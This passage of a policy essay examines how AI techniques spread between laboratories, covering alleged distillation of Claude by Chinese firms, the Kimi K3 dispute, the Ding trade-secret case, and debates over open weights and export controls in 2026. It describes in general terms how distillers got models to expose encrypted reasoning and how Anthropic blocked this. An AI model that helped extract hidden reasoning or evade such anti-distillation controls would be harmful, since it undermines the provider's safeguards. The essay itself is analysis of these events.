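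When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Training on the answers takes longer, but a rival gets access to a leader's newest work sooner this way than through a paper or a departing employee.

These are one company's allegations about its competitors, and they come mostly from its own records. Anthropic said it had high confidence in them because account and network data pointed to particular laboratories and, in Moonshot's case, matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also argued that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on such extraction, and that this strengthens the case for the export controls it supports. The number of exchanges isn't enough to establish that progress depends on extraction. To test that claim, someone would have to train the same model with and without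 Claude's answers and compare the results.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop it. He also claimed that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between ways of reaching American models (AFP, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). He presented no evidence that K3 contained anything from Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

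Moonshot had already denied that K3 was a copy. *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, credited the company's own work on attention, the connections between layers, and an optimiser that he said gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as others get from 40 trillion. Even if those techniques are all real, Moonshot could still have trained on Claude's answers.

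The dates are a stronger objection. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that by the government's account the company had trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also found several AI experts who called the accusation political or reckless. The window may have been longer, since Fable 5 had a score on Artificial Analysis's index by mid-June. Either way, it was too short for Fable to have shaped K3's pretraining, but long enough for a late round of training on a few billion tokens. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models at any time.

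On the other side, the Russian news outlet The Insider (2026) described a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research. He found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests K3 learned from a good deal of Claude's text, but some of that text could have come from ordinary web pages, as DeepSeek said of the OpenAI text in its own training data. The analysis also doesn't show whether the text came from Fable or an earlier Claude.

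Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported in September that one case of illicit distillation had involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. That makes the accusation more plausible, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributed to K3. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, disliked the release of K3's weights but conceded that distillation could not explain the model's performance, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. His concession is stronger evidence than Moonshot's denial because he works for a competitor.

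On Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally scored above Claude Opus 4.8 and below Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). A model trained on another model's outputs usually scores below that model on the skills it copies. If Moonshot trained K3 only on the outputs of older Claude models, it must have gained the rest of K3's ability in some other way.

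### When the leaders closed the routes

In the second half of 2026 it became harder for Chinese companies to use American models and chips, which partly tests what they had been relying on. If they already had the knowledge and the means to use it, having less access should make little difference.

Anthropic encrypts the reasoning its models write before they answer, but distillers had found ways to make the models reveal it. The company blocked a common method for accounts opened on or after 31 August, then for all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company started with new accounts because most of the abuse came from them. Anthropic also stopped accounts from reading reasoning collected by unconnected accounts, so a banned distiller can't easily continue from another account.

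Meanwhile the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region then had spare computing capacity, which suggests the rules were keeping customers away. It also cites a report in The Information that hidden reasoning had become a problem for DeepSeek.

If followers depended mainly on answers from leaders' models, they should now fall behind most in the skills those answers were meant to teach, such as programming with software tools. If they depended on rented chips, they should release models later and fall behind more evenly across skills. Z.ai's postponed releases fit the second pattern, but a shortage of good training data might also delay a model.

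Nobody can yet separate these effects. The restrictions arrived within a few months of each other and affected many of the same companies. They also interact, since large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, as Anthropic points out. The leaders also released much better models that autumn, so followers could have fallen further behind even without the restrictions.

It is also too early to expect much change in the lag. In the simplified equation, the follower that closes a tenth of the gap each month trails by 4 months. If it suddenly began closing only a twentieth, its lag would head towards 8 months. But after three months the lag would have grown by only about 0.6 months, to 4.6, and different testers disagree by more than that about a single model.

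Comparing companies may later help separate the effects of the rental rules from those of the defences against distillation. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, so the rental rules should affect it less over time, while the defences will affect it as much as anyone. If DeepSeek falls behind as fast as companies that had rented Nvidia chips, the loss of American models' outputs is more likely to be a cause. But Huawei's chips are weaker, which would make the comparison less clear because they could also slow DeepSeek down.

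DeepSeek matched o1 in four months without seeing its chain of thought, but it already had much of the method and could use answers that a program could check. Lack of access to the chain of thought may be a much bigger obstacle for a follower that wants to teach its model long office tasks, because nobody has a simple way to check the results.

A wider lag in 2027 would therefore be evidence against the claim that Chinese laboratories already had everything they needed. It would not show that they lacked methods, because they might know what to do but have too few chips to do it. In that case, a published technique that saves compute would be more useful to them than before.

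### Google's stolen files

Theft can give a rival the leader's own documents, which distillation can't. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the system that organises thousands of them into a supercomputer. A few weeks after the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan.

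Google had locked its buildings, logged file transfers and limited access to these documents, but it learned of the main thefts only in late December 2023, 19 months after they began. On this evidence, Zuckerberg's low opinion of security at technology companies seems fair.

The files were much harder to use than to take. In November 2023, a year and a half after the first upload, a document circulated at Zhisuan still said "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. According to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), Ding's lawyers said prosecutors had no proof that anyone had used the material commercially. A start-up with detailed drawings of a Google chip still has to find someone to manufacture it. The software might have been more useful, but Google wrote it for its own machines, so Zhisuan would have had to adapt it.

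In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that the trial showed no sign that Ding meant to pass secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, only that he came to want to make money from the theft. Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison for the trade-secret offences. Ding is appealing.

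One engineer's failure to build a supercomputer from stolen files is weak evidence about what a government could do. An intelligence service might pass documents to a company with thousands of engineers and its own chip designers. It would also try to avoid the mistakes that brought Ding to court, so the public record probably contains more clumsy thefts than successful ones.

### What only people carry

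Some knowledge never gets into files. An engineer who has trained several large models may recognise early that a training run is going wrong, or guess which of ten settings to change first, but be unable to write a reliable rule for either. Economists and historians of technology call this tacit knowledge. Cottier's estimate that a team needed two years of collective experience to copy GPT-3 partly measures how much tacit knowledge the task required.

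Aschenbrenner worried about a different kind of secret, one that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. "Reward only the final answer, not each step" is an example. Knowing it would have spared DeepSeek some failed experiments, and an employee could have passed it on without changing jobs. The skill to make such a training run work takes much longer to pass on, and people usually learn it by working alongside those who have it.

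A researcher who changes employers brings both, but to only one company at a time, and what they remember of the old laboratory's methods goes out of date. The old employer also loses the researcher, whereas Google still had its files after Ding copied them. Epoch AI notes that some researchers move from the richest laboratories to ones with less compute, such as from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but others move the opposite way, especially from universities into industry. It adds that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay in the United States. So on balance, these moves may help the leaders more than the followers.

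Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, is an exception. Yang took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and interned at Google Brain and Meta, then turned down a job at Apple and went home to Beijing, according to an article by Elly Rostoum for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. Nothing in that history involves taking a secret, and Yang would have learned a great deal about research in those years without taking any documents.

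DeepSeek took another route. Liang Wenfeng earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University and reportedly made a point of hiring researchers trained in China. A company can evidently develop this kind of skill at home, although we can't tell from these two histories how much time foreign experience saves. DeepSeek's researchers also had access to foreign work. Most of the techniques in DeepSeek-V3 came from outsiders' papers, and engineers gain practical skill by trying such techniques.

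### Does a leak justify publishing?

Compared with a paper, a leak usually gives a rival less and costs it more.

| Route | What the rival gets | How soon | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | An explanation of the method | On release | Everyone |
| Distillation | The model's behaviour on the questions asked | Collecting can start within a day; training takes weeks or months | Companies that can get and keep access |
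| Staff move | Skill, and methods remembered up to the day of leaving | Months | One employer |
| Stolen files | Whatever the thief could reach | No known product after 18 months in Ding's case | The thief's company or government |

A leaker can also put everything online at once, as happened with LLaMA's weights. The effect was much the same as if Meta had published them. A company that expects to lose its weights to a leak gains very little by withholding them. But Meta had already sent the files to many outsiders, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers.

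Suppose three followers would each need 18 months to find a technique on their own, but only 3 months to absorb a paper about it. If nothing leaks, publication saves each of them 15 months, or 45 in all. Now suppose a departing employee takes the technique to one of the three, which gets it working after 9 months. Publication would then save that company 6 months and the other two 15 each, or 36 in all, which is four-fifths of the saving without a leak. Publication would make no difference only if the leak let all three get the technique working as quickly as the paper would.

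The leader also has some room to respond to leaks. Anthropic could close accounts and change how its models handle their reasoning, but a laboratory can't recall a paper or weights that thousands of people have copied.

Rostoum argues that export controls give American companies only "a handful of years" and that Beijing will get advanced AI sooner or later. People often make the same argument about secrets. Even if it is true, a short delay can still be valuable, as in Bostrom's hypothetical case of a developer that needed just six months to make its system safe.

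A better reply is that secrecy hurts the wrong followers, those who won't copy or steal. A university that obeys a company's terms won't open fake accounts, and it has no spies. Some companies, such as Microsoft, also choose not to train on rivals' models. If a laboratory stops publishing, these followers lose the knowledge altogether, while a state willing to steal may only be delayed. Commey's argument about states that already have a substitute leads to a similar conclusion.

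This reply is most convincing for the weights of a model that several developers have already matched. A state gains little from another such model, and a university may have no other way to study one. The reply is less convincing for a new training method. Even a state that could steal the method would save time and avoid risk by reading a complete account of it, and the companies accused of distilling Claude read published papers too. Ding's conviction was the first in the United States for AI-related economic espionage, until the judge overturned that part of the verdict, but the case doesn't show that a state obtained anything. Governments may well have taken more without being caught, but a laboratory that publishes on that assumption also gives its method to every other rival.

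## What laboratories and governments reveal by what they withhold

Researchers want credit for their discoveries, so a laboratory that stops them from publishing will find it harder to hire. It also gives up any improvements that outsiders would have made to its methods. A laboratory that still withholds a method presumably believes that at least one rival lacks it and could use it.

The belief that publishing helps rivals may be wrong, or may apply only to some rivals. According to a second-hand account of o1's release, OpenAI employees thought the other leading companies had already worked out something similar, yet OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought. If so, OpenAI was probably guarding against companies further behind, or against distillation.

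Companies also keep quiet for reasons that have nothing to do with what rivals know. Each reason would lead them to hide different things.

| Reason for secrecy | What the company would hide | What it could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals lack the method | Anything that improves its next model, even small savings | Old methods, and models that others have matched |
| Safety | Models with dangerous abilities, and ways to build them | Harmless models |
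| Legal caution | Where the training data came from | Architecture and algorithms |
| Reputation | Results that make its products look bad | Everything else |

### GPT-4 and DeepMind's embargo

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected that to change.

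Legal caution could explain why OpenAI said nothing about its data, but not why it hid the number of weights. So Sutskever's explanation is believable, and it implies that OpenAI thought rivals could learn something from a fuller report. DeepSeek took about 14 months to match GPT-4, so publishing GPT-4's methods could have saved it that long at most.

Google researchers published the transformer, which OpenAI then used to build GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and requiring more approvals before publication. One former researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish is a career killer.

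An embargo delays the moment when rivals can start to absorb a paper. With *D* for the months a rival would need to find the technique alone and *A* for the months it needs to absorb the paper:

acceleration = max(0, *D* − *A* − length of embargo)

Suppose rivals need three months to absorb a paper. A rival that would have found the technique on its own in nine months saves six months if the paper is published immediately, but nothing if it is published after a six-month embargo. For a rival that would have needed 18 months, the embargo cuts the saving from 15 months to nine. A six-month embargo therefore makes most sense for a company worried about close competitors. If DeepMind had thought OpenAI and Anthropic already knew its techniques, it would have had little reason to impose an embargo that annoyed its researchers.

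The Financial Times also reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look worse than its rivals. Withholding a paper for that reason protects the company's reputation and doesn't indicate what rivals know. DeepMind's embargo is good evidence that it thinks some of its papers are valuable to competitors, but outsiders can't infer that any particular unpublished paper is.

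### OpenAI gives away weights and keeps the recipe

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how, before the release, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model, which had about 120 billion weights, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models but did not substantially advance what they could do. The researchers said these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

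Others can test this version of the "already available" argument because OpenAI compared its model with models that anyone could download. But the comparison was about misuse, and OpenAI did not estimate how much the weights would help another developer build a better model.

OpenAI described the models' architecture, which anyone could have worked out from the files, but it published neither the training data nor the details of its reinforcement learning. Releasing the models while withholding this information makes sense if OpenAI believed that rivals had comparable models but did not know how it had trained its own.

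OpenAI had commercial reasons both for making its models proprietary and for planning a new open one. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* (2025) traces OpenAI's turn to proprietary models to Microsoft's initial $1 billion investment, and notes that OpenAI planned the open model as open models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek were becoming popular. Altman had written in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source.

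### Meta closes its models, then opens one

Meta was the best-known American advocate of open weights until 2025. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it withheld the weights, the code and the architecture, according to Quartz (2026).

People gave different explanations for the change. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", especially in biology, according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. Bloomberg's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, by Griffin and Wagner, says that Meta had begun to prefer models it could keep proprietary and charge for. Neither explanation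 depends on what rivals knew. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported at the launch that Meta already planned to release an open version, so it may have intended only a delay from the start.

Zuckerberg announced Meta's return to open models on 10 August in the essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that innovations in AI "are quickly copied and absorbed within months", which supports the view that rivals will soon know whatever a company has found. But in the next sentence he called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". If so, a company that thinks its rivals are only months behind still has a strong reason to keep its methods secret, because a paper that lets a rival catch up in two months instead of four would shorten its lead by two months.

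He also credited chip export controls with slowing foreign laboratories, so he evidently thinks compute is a real obstacle for them. He defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", which would help Meta, as it has been trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. AFP pointed out in Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) that looser rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over both.

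Meta published a small model, Muse Glimmer, on the day of the essay and promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark, which it released on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion weights, of which the model uses 42 billion for each token. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2. Meta had updated the closed model in early August, so it apparently kept these weights to itself for about ten weeks, slightly longer than the lead Zuckerberg considered very valuable.

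Meta gave the open version extra safety training, which fits Wang's explanation. The licence lets many developers use it free but limits commercial use, which fits Bloomberg's. Meta included "US" in the announcement's title, so it wasn't claiming to have the world's best open model, and Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3 in July. Chinese laboratories therefore probably had little to gain from running Meta's model, though its design might still have contained something new to them.

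*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, which said that closing models would not keep them from China, because China could steal them. If China were Meta's only concern, withholding Muse Wonder would be pointless. Meta must think that secrecy protects it from someone, most likely customers who would otherwise run the model without paying and competitors who would adapt it.

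### Chinese companies and their terms

Moonshot and Alibaba have changed their terms, and the changes protect income much better than knowledge. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its largest models, but asked for a share of the revenue when other companies sell access to them. Moonshot had already done the same.

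A rival laboratory can still download these weights, study the design and compare the model with its own. The revenue terms affect companies that would otherwise sell access to a Chinese model and keep all the revenue. Alibaba and Moonshot therefore seem to worry more about losing customers than about teaching competitors. Webster thinks Alibaba closed Qwen 3.6 for commercial reasons too, because the company has a large cloud business and wants customers to run the model there.

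Moonshot has far fewer chips. Scientific American reported that it stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve them. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines, and Moonshot profits from that through a revenue share. A company in this position has good reason to publish even if it thinks rivals will learn a great deal. Moonshot's openness is therefore only weak evidence for Liang Wenfeng's claim that a company loses nothing by publishing. Meta's secrecy also does little to show that rivals lacked what it hid.

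### When "already available" became a rule

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that President Biden had ordered. The NTIA assessed the marginal risks and benefits of open weights compared with closed models and other existing technology, and found too little evidence to justify restricting them at that point. It recommended that the government gather more evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

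Marginal risk is a reasonable test for fraud or weapons, but the marginal risk can be very small even when a competitor gains a lot. A Chinese company with an equally good model could still save months by studying how an American model handles long texts. The NTIA's test would also need to compare how long rivals would take to build their next model with and without the release.

The Commerce Department turned the idea into a legal exemption six months later. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, starting at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. It exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download something better.

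The threshold for this second exemption would have risen as open models improved. If open models match closed ones after four to eight months, as most estimates for 2026 suggest, a new closed model would lose most of its protection in about that time. An open release from any developer in the world could have raised the threshold, so a strong enough model from DeepSeek might have freed an American company to export its own weights. The exemption also treated two equally capable models as equally useful to a rival, although the closed one might contain an unpublished design.

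The compute threshold also had a weakness, since a rule that covers only the largest training runs can miss capable models trained with less compute. Days after the department issued the rule, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only a twenty-fifth of the compute in the threshold.

The exemption for published weights may have had as much to do with politics as with any judgment about what rivals knew. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* attributes it partly to the backlash against a California bill that would have covered open models. The article also distinguishes, as the rule did not, between states such as China that may already have powerful closed models and smaller groups that depend on open ones.

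The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended friendly countries. These reasons had little to do with open weights, so the withdrawal didn't settle whether "already available" was a good test, and nobody saw how the moving exemption worked in practice.

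### The dispute of 2026

American officials returned to the subject after Chinese companies released a series of strong open models in the summer of 2026, and considered two kinds of restriction. One would stop Americans from using Chinese open models. Its supporters worry about security, dependence on China and lost sales, and these concerns apply whether or not Chinese developers learn from American publications. The other would limit what American companies may publish, which could slow China only if Chinese developers don't already know what those companies know.

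In August, Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argued that the second kind would not slow China and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year. The argument is strong for weights, because the best open models were already Chinese, but weaker for methods. Moonshot had just used a version of Nvidia's published LatentMoE design in Kimi K3, so even the leading Chinese developer of open models was still learning from American papers.

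In July, *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argued more broadly that restricting a model doesn't contain its abilities. Its main example was Anthropic's Mythos, which had found serious faults in widely used software. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported comparable results on the same software using several older open models together.

But the firms were searching software in which Anthropic had already announced faults, so they knew where to look and that there was something to find. Rivals gained the same advantage when they learned that o1 worked. In the British and American browser tests, even Kimi K3 did far worse than the best American models. The older models may have been able to find more than people had realised, but they were not generally equal to Mythos.

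On 24 July Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They said open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and help defenders find weaknesses, though they accepted that nobody can recall weights after release. They also warned that restrictions could drive innovation overseas, which was the closest they came to arguing that rivals already know what American companies publish.

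Many of the letter's signatories also had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia and AMD make the chips that run them, and, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out, Microsoft and Google sell access to them through their own services. The letter defends the freedom to release weights but does not commit signatories to releasing any, so Google could sign it while keeping its best Gemini models closed.

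OpenAI signed the letter a few days late. The Decoder also relays a New York Times report that both OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which compete with theirs on price. If the report is right, OpenAI's lobbying conflicts with the letter, whose signatories opposed restrictions on open models in general. A commercial motive would explain it, since OpenAI would benefit from being free to release its own weights while facing less competition from other developers' weights.

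### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July Amodei published a reply in which he described open models without dangerous abilities as "a public good", according to Quartz (2026). He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated banning open weights "as a category". He called for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

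He argued that openness does not necessarily favour defenders. An AI model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted developers to test for such dangers before release instead of assuming an answer.

Anthropic's view of its rivals is almost the opposite of the publishers'. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* explains that Anthropic thinks its rivals are short of compute and lack some of its models' capabilities, and that distillation lets them catch up with much less compute. Anthropic's conduct mostly fits this view. It keeps Claude's weights private, encrypts the models' reasoning and closes accounts that it suspects of distilling. It would have much less reason to do this if Chinese developers already had everything they could learn from Claude.

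All three of Anthropic's proposals would also hold back companies that undercut its prices, so its conduct would look much the same if it cared only about sales. Its denial is consistent with the lobbying that the New York Times reported, because a company can oppose a general ban on open weights and still want restrictions on particular Chinese models. However, Amodei said that protectionist bans would not address his most serious national security concerns.

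### What Washington did

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan favoured open models that anyone in the world could adapt. A year later, its officials accused Moonshot of stealing American technology. TechRadar reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP" and threatened sanctions for covert distillation on an industrial scale.

Yet on 4 August the White House told American companies that its new programme of voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models from China, according to people quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. By November, officials had still not punished any Chinese AI company over distillation. They were considering a milder measure, requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters, in The Straits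 Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, described this as a way to discourage the models' use without angering industry or Beijing.

The administration's actions on chips don't fit its words either. If compute is what holds Chinese developers back, the administration should be especially reluctant to let them buy chips. But in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. In November the department tightened its rules on renting restricted chips abroad. These decisions also reflected trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying, and it is hard to find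 in them one consistent view of what Chinese developers lack.

The clearest case of withholding came on 12 June, when the department ordered Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over hacking concerns. Both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. The department judged that others did not already have equivalent abilities, and the later browser tests suggest it was partly right. But R Street argues that the shutdown also helped Chinese developers by showing foreign customers that Washington could switch off an American model at any time.

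### What Beijing might withhold

R Street also wrote in July that Beijing seemed to be considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. In August, Webster found no decision to impose such limits. President Xi Jinping had just called for openness in AI, but in the same speech he asked for more attention to risk and control. Webster concludes that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

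The Chinese government could stop these releases, so Webster infers that it did not think DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 posed an unacceptable risk. Part of his explanation resembles the claim that rivals already know, because the US government can already get models with stronger hacking abilities from American companies and so gains little from a Chinese release. Several Chinese experts also told him that because Chinese models are about six months behind, American laboratories should run into any new danger first, which would give Beijing time to react.

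This reasoning applies better to a model's capabilities than to the methods Chinese companies used to build it. Microsoft based its reinforcement learning on an algorithm that DeepSeek published, and Thinking Machines prepared its first model partly with answers from Kimi K2.5. American developers have therefore gained from Chinese openness even though the United States leads.

If Beijing imposes limits, it might be trying to keep such methods at home. It might equally be responding to American chip controls, or worried about cyberattacks carried out with Chinese models, which Webster thinks could lead to a clampdown. Limits would therefore not prove that Chinese officials think Americans have much to learn. Chinese companies are still publishing, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

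### Where matters stood in December 2026

By the start of December, the dispute had not led to any general federal restriction on releasing weights or downloading Chinese ones. Congress was concentrating on chips. According to Lau and colleagues, House leaders from both parties wanted to add export restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese companies remote access to them. That approach relies on compute being the main obstacle for Chinese developers, however much they know. The Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January and had not yet settled on an approach to AI.

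In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems and from the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. Their report, described in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, alleges that some Chinese developers sped up their progress by extracting abilities from American models. It also finds that the United States has too few competitive open-weight models and calls for stronger domestic alternatives. If American companies respond by releasing open weights, Chinese developers will be able to download those models and distil them without opening fraudulent accounts.
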